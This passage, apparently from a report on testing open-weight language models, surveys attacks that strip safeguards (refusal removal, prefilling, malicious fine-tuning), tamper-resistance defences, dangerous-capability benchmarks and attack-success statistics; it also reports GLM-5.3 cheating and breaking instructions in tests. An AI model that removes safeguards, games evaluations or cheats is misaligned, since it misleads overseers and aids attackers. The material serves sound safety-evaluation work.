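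Model size also affects how much a successful attack matters, because a small model may comply but provide little dangerous information. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the difference in dangerous capabilities between safeguarded and modified models. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on biochemical and cyber tasks, and found that the difference grew with model size.

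TamperBench's nine attacks don't include refusal removal, which, according to research cited by NPR, is the most common way to strip safeguards from models on Hugging Face. A developer using TamperBench would have to add that attack.

### Training models to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to make refusals survive an attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses after them. A later method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that training the model on harmful examples also damages its general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. AntiDote, from Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, trains the model against a second network that learns to generate malicious LoRA weights.

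Designers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the strength of the attacks, as Hossain and colleagues show with a defence called Booster. They first tuned its settings against a weak attack, which used little training and mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version they tried.

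None of the seven defences tested, each on three models, withstood the whole set of attacks. TAR did best on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 40% to below 10%, which mostly hurts legitimate users, since attackers could still make those models comply.

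### Cheaper attacks on the same defences

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and removed the refusals directly. They produced 96 differently edited copies of each model and counted a request as successful if any copy gave a harmful answer. They also measured how well a single copy did when they picked it in advance on other requests. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

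| Defence | MMLU score before the attack | Success with plain requests | Success with one edited copy | Success with any of 96 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 13% | Not reported | 85% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 5% | 6% | 26% |

The 96-copy figures apply to a patient attacker who can switch between copies. The single-copy column is closer to the case of someone who downloads one stripped model from Hugging Face. In that column, SEAM still fails on most requests and TAR looks strong, but TAR had already lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points. TAR's 26% is also doubtful, because another experiment in the same paper, apparently with a different set-up, gives 83% for refusal removal on the same model, defence and set of requests. Prefilling added only a few points on BeaverTails, though the researchers used a weak version of the attack with one generic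 opening.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that simulates refusal removal during training. On its own, it reduced the success rate of refusal removal on Llama 3.1 8B from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it reduced the success rate of refusal removal to 67% and that of fine-tuning to 43%. This is an improvement, but an attacker can still get harmful answers to two thirds of requests. On a small Gemma model, the defence also increased refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%.

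*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 study, reaches a similar conclusion with other models. It tests Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct (whose developers built safety into its main training) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a SEAM-style self-destructive safeguard. One group of attacks combines a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removes refusal from the model's internal representations. Both substantially raised the rate of harmful responses without any training, including from models whose safeguards were meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. The three models are small, so the study is better evidence about the defences than about today's strongest releases.

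The study proposes testing a model in tiers before release, starting with prompts, then internal representations, then weights. This order saves money, because a developer can discover in an afternoon that its fine-tuning defence fails against a system prompt. But no tier can replace another. The results show that a model that survives resource-intensive attacks can still fail against simpler ones.

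### Keeping knowledge out of the model

All these defences try to stop a model from using knowledge it has. Pretraining data filtering instead removes hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. An attacker can still remove the model's refusals, but then has to teach it the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filter flagged any document with at least two terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

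The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but isn't itself dangerous. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, although guessing among four options should score 25%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models scored near chance. Their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

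The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the hazardous topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best defences added after training. They also learned nothing hazardous from fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles, though the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

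This is the strongest result for any defence discussed here, but an attack is still affordable. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. An attacker with better data could train for longer. The models were also well behind the best of their size, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work. A larger model might infer some of the missing material from what remains.

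Adding documents with false information about biological threats gave the filtered models no further protection. It often raised their scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the models still learned from the false documents how the subject's questions and answers usually look.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that it may fail for narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking. Results also seem to depend on how a developer filters, since OpenAI found its filtering of gpt-oss ineffective.

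Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised another objection with the Financial Times. A model that has no information about a danger may fail to detect malicious use. This is a fair concern for a hosted chatbot, but it matters less for a model that an attacker runs privately, because the attacker can remove the model's refusals whether or not it detects the misuse.

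### When the user supplies the documents

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, even when the abstract contained the answer, so the researchers combined it with filtering. But every defence failed when they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts.

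Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be worse than an unfiltered one at finding and combining the right papers. They know of no direct test of this in large models. An abstract that contains the answer is also much easier to use than a set of papers that each contain part of it, so the open-book result may overstate how well a filtered model would do on a real project.

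A developer that relies on filtering should test the model on its own, after fine-tuning on papers in the field, with relevant documents in the prompt, and with both. O'Brien and colleagues would have missed the attack that beat every defence they tried if they had stopped after the fine-tuning test.

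## Measuring what the model can do once refusals are gone

Since attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer also needs to know what they could do with the model afterwards. A refusal test only measures how the released model behaves, whereas a capability test measures what the model knows and can do, ideally including what it could do after an attacker has trained it further. A model may refuse everything and still be very useful to an attacker who modifies it, or refuse nothing but know too little to help.

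In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI criticise earlier open releases for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. They tested gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights. One of their biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above their approximate human-expert baseline of 20%.

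A score of zero makes people suspicious, but a model that refuses only some questions can simply look less capable. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions in a test and gets half of the others right. It scores 30%, which looks like the score of a weaker model that answers everything. If it knows just as much about the questions it refused, it could score 50% once someone removes the refusals. Testers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers, as with prompts that a provider's filter blocks, and then repeat the test on a copy that doesn't refuse.

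### Getting a model to show its full ability

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full capability. Removing refusals is one part of it. Developers often do this by training a helpful-only model, a version that complies with every request, for internal tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists other methods that developers report, including giving the model tools such as a terminal, letting it reason for longer, rewriting prompts after studying its failures, and training it further for the task. Some developers also count a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

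Even scores on harmless tests depend on this effort. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers to mathematics problems, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also usually gets lower scores than others do on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and suspects that the cause is differences in system prompts, supporting software and limits on text length. A low score on a virology test may likewise be partly due to the testers' set-up. People who download the weights can keep looking for a better set-up for years after the testers' few weeks are over.

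A jailbroken model is a poor substitute for a helpful-only one. When CAISI used the most effective public jailbreak to ask GLM-5.2 malicious hacking questions, the answers tended to contain fewer relevant details than its answers to plain questions. A tester who relied on that jailbreak could have underestimated the model's knowledge.

### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. Testers act as attackers and train the model further to remove its refusals and raise its dangerous capabilities as far as they can.

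The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers used OpenAI's own training system, which most outside groups couldn't match.

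They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained it separately for biology and hacking. For biology, they taught the model to search the web more effectively and gave it specialised data, some of which a novice probably couldn't have assembled. They focused particularly on finding errors in laboratory protocols, because the model was furthest behind human experts there in early experiments. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text.

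A model can do well on questions from its training without having learned anything it can use elsewhere. The researchers therefore used the professional-level hacking challenges only for the final test. They used another public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. In biology, they built a test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that could not be found online. Each protocol came with three questions about what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts with doctorates answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline.

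The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", a risk level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help they couldn't otherwise get in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss did worse than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below "High" too. That argument assumes the benchmarks measure the abilities that matter for the threshold.

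### Results in biology

Most of the improvement in biology came from web browsing and removing refusals. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests.

| Test | What it measures | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
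| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80%, the experts' most common answers | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54%, a strong expert | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | The level of a strong expert | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

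The model did well on written questions that test biological expertise, but even with the extra training it was still worse than the experts at debugging protocols. This matters because experiments often fail, and someone who can't work out why may never complete one. But the model might still help a person who already has some laboratory experience and needs only the written knowledge.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, provided four further tests covering dangerous pathogens, general molecular biology, problems in virology experiments, and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The virology test had only 101 questions that didn't require images, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A lead of 3–5 points on a single test of that size would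 mean little, but averaging four tests reduces the noise. The comparison doesn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio's analysis.

The researchers also tried taking the most common answer from several copies of the model on each multiple-choice question. This didn't help, probably because the copies tended to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Filtering gpt-oss's training data had little visible effect on its performance in biology. OpenAI had used an existing filter to remove some hazardous material and had cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the same cut. The two models performed similarly in biology.

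This is consistent with the much better results O'Brien and colleagues got from filtering, because they removed every document their strictest filter flagged, while OpenAI left about half of the text in the affected datasets. A model trained on fifty documents about a technique instead of a hundred can still learn it. The comparison also involves only two models, which may differ in other ways. It is weak evidence against filtering in general, though it is decent evidence that removing half of the text is not enough.

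### Results in hacking

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in hacking. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. All the models, including o3, scored 0% on five simulated computer networks (four easy and one of medium difficulty) unless they received hints.

Removing refusals couldn't raise gpt-oss's hacking scores, because the original model had never refused a hacking task. Web access hardly helped either. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, or abandoned good approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking. A later model that is better at long tasks could therefore be a better hacker without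 any special training in hacking.

Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, including training on successful solutions by a stronger OpenAI model. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again. A model that has misunderstood a challenge will often misunderstand it again, so the researchers took the usual formula for k independent tries, each with success probability p, and added a further number, α:

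chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α = 1, every try counts in full, but with α = 0.5, a hundred tries are worth only ten independent ones. If p is 5%, the probability that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds is more than 99% with α = 1 and about 40% with α = 0.5. From their own data, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

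Giving a model web access also lets it cheat, because people publish solutions to hacking challenges. OpenAI's team blocked the sites that carried them and saw no cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model violated its instructions in tests by Irregular. Copying an answer or breaking the rules to get one can make a model look more skilled than it is, though a willingness to break rules is itself a concern in a hacking tool.

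### What gpt-oss added to existing risk

OpenAI's case for release rested partly on the model's marginal risk. If E stands for all existing models and tools and m for the new model, then

marginal risk of m = risk with E and m − risk with E alone

Nobody can measure either risk directly, so testers compare benchmark scores. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but didn't substantially advance what open models could do. The 2025 abstract states that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract of the later conference version concludes that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

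The comparison with other open models was uneven. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but tested its rivals mostly unmodified, except for a search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1. Suppose gpt-oss and a rival would both score 50 before malicious fine-tuning and 60 after it. If only gpt-oss is fine-tuned, it appears to add ten points when it adds none. The researchers acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst case. When they compared the original gpt-oss with the others, all without browsing, at least one existing open model scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. The uneven comparison therefore probably overstates what gpt-oss added, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more convincing.

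Comparing the model with a rival does not show that the absolute risk was low. If the rival also has hidden abilities, the difference between the models is smaller but the danger from both is greater. The researchers list among their limitations that the training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and they didn't put the filtered biology documents back into the training. They accept that a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model.

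The comparison with o3 has a different bias. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Outsiders couldn't run that version and had to use OpenAI's service, where safeguards applied. If attackers got less from o3 than the helpful-only version could provide, gpt-oss added more to what they could use than the comparison suggests.

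Small increases can also add up. If each new open model scores three points higher than the best existing one, ten releases add 30 points, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well. One way to do this is to compare each new model with both the best existing open model and a fixed baseline, such as the open models available at the start of 2025, to show the total increase.

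### The assessment of Kimi K3

The July 2026 assessment by UK AISI / CAISI shows that open models had become much better at hacking by the time Kimi K3 came out, almost a year after gpt-oss.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible achievements, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of achievements the model earns across all the vulnerabilities.

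| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks ending in full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3's average score of 32% came from partial progress. K3 never reached full code execution, which would let an attacker take over the target, so the average alone makes it look more skilled than it is. But zero successes in 41 tries doesn't prove that it can't do this. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41.

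K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is also a little uncertain. CAISI's own report, two weeks earlier, gave GLM-5.2 a different score on the same benchmark, 21.4%, perhaps because the set-up differed. K3's lead is either 8 points or almost 11, depending on which GLM-5.2 score is used.

The network attack took place in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The joint team took this as evidence that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

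The simulation is easier than a real attack because the network has no human defenders or defensive software, the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the goal exists. An attacker on a real network might have to work slowly to avoid detection, and might find no way in. Still, in OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. Those networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the weak hacking results for gpt-oss are no longer a good guide to what open models can do.

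The joint team tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that blocked attempts wouldn't lower their scores and make K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals can't explain its lower scores.

This makes the assessment a good measure of how far K3 was behind the leading closed models, but a poor measure of its marginal risk. Criminals can't get Anthropic or OpenAI to turn off their safeguards, so they have to choose between a stronger model with safeguards and a weaker one without them. K3 could therefore make them considerably more capable even though it is well behind the frontier.

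The assessment didn't measure K3's worst case either, since the joint team tested the model through Moonshot's service and didn't fine-tune it. Fine-tuning for hacking did little for gpt-oss, which suggests the omission might not matter much. But that is one result from an older and weaker model, and K3 may have had more ability that fine-tuning could bring out.

### SaferAI and CAISI on GLM-5.2

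SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks it received.

GLM-5.2 had a refusal rate of zero in SaferAI's tests, so refusals did not lower its capability score, and removing its refusal behavior would have changed the score little. Further training might still have raised it.

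GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, each of which stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without an openly malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. The model seems to have reacted more to the stated intention than to the work itself, and an attacker can leave that intention out.

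The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones, so it must have refused some. CAISI's questions may have been more openly dangerous than SaferAI's tasks. CAISI also graded the answers only for compliance and detail, so a detailed but completely wrong answer would have counted as a safeguard failure, although it might have been useless to an attacker.

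CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so no provider filter affected the results. But it left the model's built-in refusals in place, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A fuller assessment would have also tested a copy with the refusals removed. Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to compare original and modified models in this way.

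Irregular also ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which covers self-contained technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the self-contained tasks, solving three that required several exploitation steps and a change of plan when the first approach failed. An attacker who can divide a project into such tasks may get more out of the model than one who hands it the whole operation.

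### When the comparison moves

GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, but K3 overtook it in July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By September, CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

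K3's marginal risk therefore depended on its release date. In July it offered attackers something that no other open model did. If Moonshot had waited until September, the same weights might have appeared to add nothing. A developer can lower its measured marginal risk by letting a competitor go first, and each dangerous release makes the next one easier to justify. Comparing a new model with those already available can be reasonable, because a second copy of a capability may do less harm than the first. But the comparison works only if the earlier model is as easy to get, run and modify as the new one. Wallace and colleagues note that two models with the same score could still differ in ease of use and in how often they invent answers.

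The closed models used for comparison are also improving. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the jumps in hacking skill from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest AISI had seen. A new open model can therefore look weak beside closed models and still be far more dangerous than any model a criminal could download a few months earlier.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of its 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14% of its 410. Anthropic's researchers also removed refusals from a copy of GLM-5.3 and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks. The success rates don't fit easily with the joint British and American results, in which the leading closed models succeeded on about half of the tasks. The teams may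 have tested different models, given them different amounts of time, or counted successes differently. The two tests are therefore not a safe basis for concluding that open models went from 0% to 12% in two months, though GLM-5.3 does seem to have been a large step beyond K3.

### From test scores to real attacks

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Benchmarks test the model alone, so to measure uplift, researchers would have to give similar people the same task, let a randomly chosen half use the model, and compare the results. Wallace and colleagues did not run such a trial, and they describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack.

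A model's score on one step is hard to convert into the chance that a whole project succeeds. If a novice has to complete five steps, with a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that raises the chance of success at one step to 90% increases the total only to about 6%, while a model that raises it to 90% at every step increases the total to 59%. Both models could get the same excellent score on a benchmark that tests only one step.

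Expert baselines don't show how much a model would help someone in practice. Even when fine-tuned gpt-oss scores higher than a biologist on written questions, a novice using it can't necessarily do the biologist's work. The novice still needs materials, equipment and manual skill, and has to notice when the model is wrong. A novice could lose weeks to a mistaken instruction that an expert might spot immediately. An experienced person, however, may need help with only one or two steps, so a model that can't complete a project alone could still provide that help.

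Hacking involves fewer physical obstacles, and Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with human researchers as well as on benchmarks. In an experiment Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. The experiment is closer than a benchmark to how an attacker would use the model, but the model worked from public information about flaws that others had already found. The people involved were security researchers, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone with less training could have directed the model. It also doesn't show how much time the model saved, because no comparison group worked on the same flaws without it.

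## How much testing is enough

Testing could go on forever, because there is always another jailbreak to try or another way to alter the weights. To decide when to stop, a team needs a record of what it has tested and an idea of how much its results rule out.

### A table of what to test

A team can measure its coverage by listing every combination of access level, harm category and configuration as a cell in a table. Five access levels, six harm categories and four configurations (for example reasoning on, reasoning off, a quantized copy and a version with tools) make 120 cells. Few teams can examine that many properly, so a team should give each cell a priority and a budget before it starts.

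Suppose the developer of a mid-sized text model plans for three access levels, three harms and two configurations. A high-priority cell gets 30 hours of testers' time and a medium-priority cell gets 10. A low-priority cell gets 2 hours, which is enough to run an automated set of requests and read some of the answers. The numbers are illustrative, and the hours don't include computing time.

| What the attacker controls | Harm | Model alone | Model with search and documents |
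|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Chemical and biological weapons | Medium, 10 h | Medium, 10 h |
| User prompt | Hacking | Medium, 10 h | Medium, 10 h |
| User prompt | Self-harm | High, 30 h | Low, 2 h |
| Start of the response | Chemical and biological weapons | Medium, 10 h | Low, 2 h |
| Start of the response | Hacking | Medium, 10 h | Low, 2 h |
| Start of the response | Self-harm | Low, 2 h | Low, 2 h |
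| Weights | Chemical and biological weapons | High, 30 h | High, 30 h |
| Weights | Hacking | High, 30 h | High, 30 h |
| Weights | Self-harm | Medium, 10 h | Low, 2 h |

Testing priorities depend on how severe the harm is and who would use each kind of access. People who badly want help with a weapon will alter the model, so the team spends most of its weapons budget on altered copies. A person in crisis will usually just type a message, so for self-harm the team tests plain user prompts first.

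The whole plan takes 232 hours, or about six weeks for one person. If the team runs out of time after the first two access levels, it will have examined 12 of 18 cells and can truthfully report 67% coverage. But it will have completed only 43% of the planned hours and one of the five high-priority cells. It should publish the table, with the empty cells visible, alongside any percentage.

A single prompt shouldn't be enough to count a cell as covered. For each cell, the team should decide in advance how many requests to send, which types of attack to use and how to check the scoring, and count the cell only when that work is complete. The plan can change during testing, for example if an early attack works so well that further jailbreaks would add little.

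### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers send n harmful requests and the model answers none of them. If every request had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

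If an attack succeeds on none of 179 requests, the number used in the 23-strategy prefilling study, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.7% (at 95% confidence). To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 requests with no successes.

The requests in a test are rarely independent. If the 179 requests were rewordings of 30 basic questions, and the model responded the same way to every version of a question, the team would have only 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. The bound also applies only to the attack the team used, and to requests drawn the same way as those in the test. An attacker can keep asking about whatever the model handles worst instead of drawing requests at random.

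Repeating the test until no request succeeds also invalidates the bound. A model on which 2% of requests truly succeed has only a 2.7% chance of passing a test of 179 independent requests. If the team runs the test ten times with new requests and reports only the best run, the chance of reporting a pass rises to about 24%. Testers should fix the number of requests in advance and report every run.

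### Repeated attempts

An attacker with a private copy can send the same request repeatedly. If each attempt has a hypothetical 0.3% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%.

This calculation requires the success rate for one request, but testers usually report an average over many requests. Suppose a model answers 3 of 1,000 harmful requests (0.3%) on the first try. If every request has a 0.3% chance of succeeding on each try, about 260 requests will succeed within 100 tries each. But if three requests always succeed and the other 997 never do, the total after 100 tries is still three. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compliance rate of 0.3% on direct requests could fit either case, and only repeating each request would show which.

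*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to predict the results of 1,000 attempts from 100, using 159 harmful requests, three attack methods and two models, one of them the open Llama 3.1 8B. The obvious method, applying the formula above to each request's observed success rate, predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 independent attempts, and about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

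Feng and colleagues instead estimate how the success rates vary across all the requests, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If A(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n tries, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 tries is 92%. On average, this method missed the true figure by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious one. In one test on Llama with random changes to spelling and capital letters, the obvious method predicted 65%, Feng's method 89%, and the true figure was 88%.

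The best attack can also change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, random spelling changes did worse than a trained attack on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A team that drops the weaker attack after one round may therefore miss the one that a patient attacker would use.

These figures apply to an attacker who can recognise a success. It's easy to see whether a model has refused, but a novice who gets 100 answers about a laboratory procedure may not know which one is correct. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as successful only if all of a given number of attempts succeed. That measure is appropriate for an attacker who needs an attack to work reliably, but if the attacker can check the answers, it makes more sense to count a request as successful when at least one attempt succeeds.

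### Combining strategies

If one strategy works on 60% of requests and another on 50%, together they could work on anywhere from 60% to 100%. The total is 60% if the second succeeds only where the first does, and 100% if it succeeds on every request the first misses. If their successes were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, but strategies that exploit the same weakness usually overlap more than that. Testers need to keep the result for every request and strategy, because they can't calculate the overlap from the two averages.

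With those results, they can calculate two different success rates. Let S(r, a) be 1 if strategy a works on request r and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be the number of requests:

best-strategy rate = maxₐ (1/R) Σᵣ S(r, a)

any-strategy rate = (1/R) Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a)

The best-strategy rate is the share of requests that succeed with the single most successful strategy. It is relevant to an attacker who copies one published method and uses it for every request. The any-strategy rate is the share that succeed with at least one strategy, which is relevant to an attacker who keeps switching methods. For Qwen3-Next Thinking in the prefilling study, the best-strategy rate was about 32% and the any-strategy rate was about 75%.

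The any-strategy rate can't fall as testers add strategies, so a model tested with 23 will tend to look worse than one tested with five. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on comparisons like this, between numbers that don't measure the same thing. A fair comparison uses the same requests, strategies and number of tries for both models. It also needs a control with the same number of plain requests, like the one Struppek and colleagues used.

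### What counts as a success

In most studies, an automated judge decides which attacks succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Many of the others reused an earlier paper's definition or let the judge decide what counted as harm.

The researchers ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two small Llama models. The attack added a computed string of characters to each request. One researcher labelled every response by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes the researcher had identified.

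Some judges made plain errors. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher considered harmless, and 32 of these appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. In other cases the judges defined a successful attack differently. When a model answered a request for fake news with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted the joke as a success.

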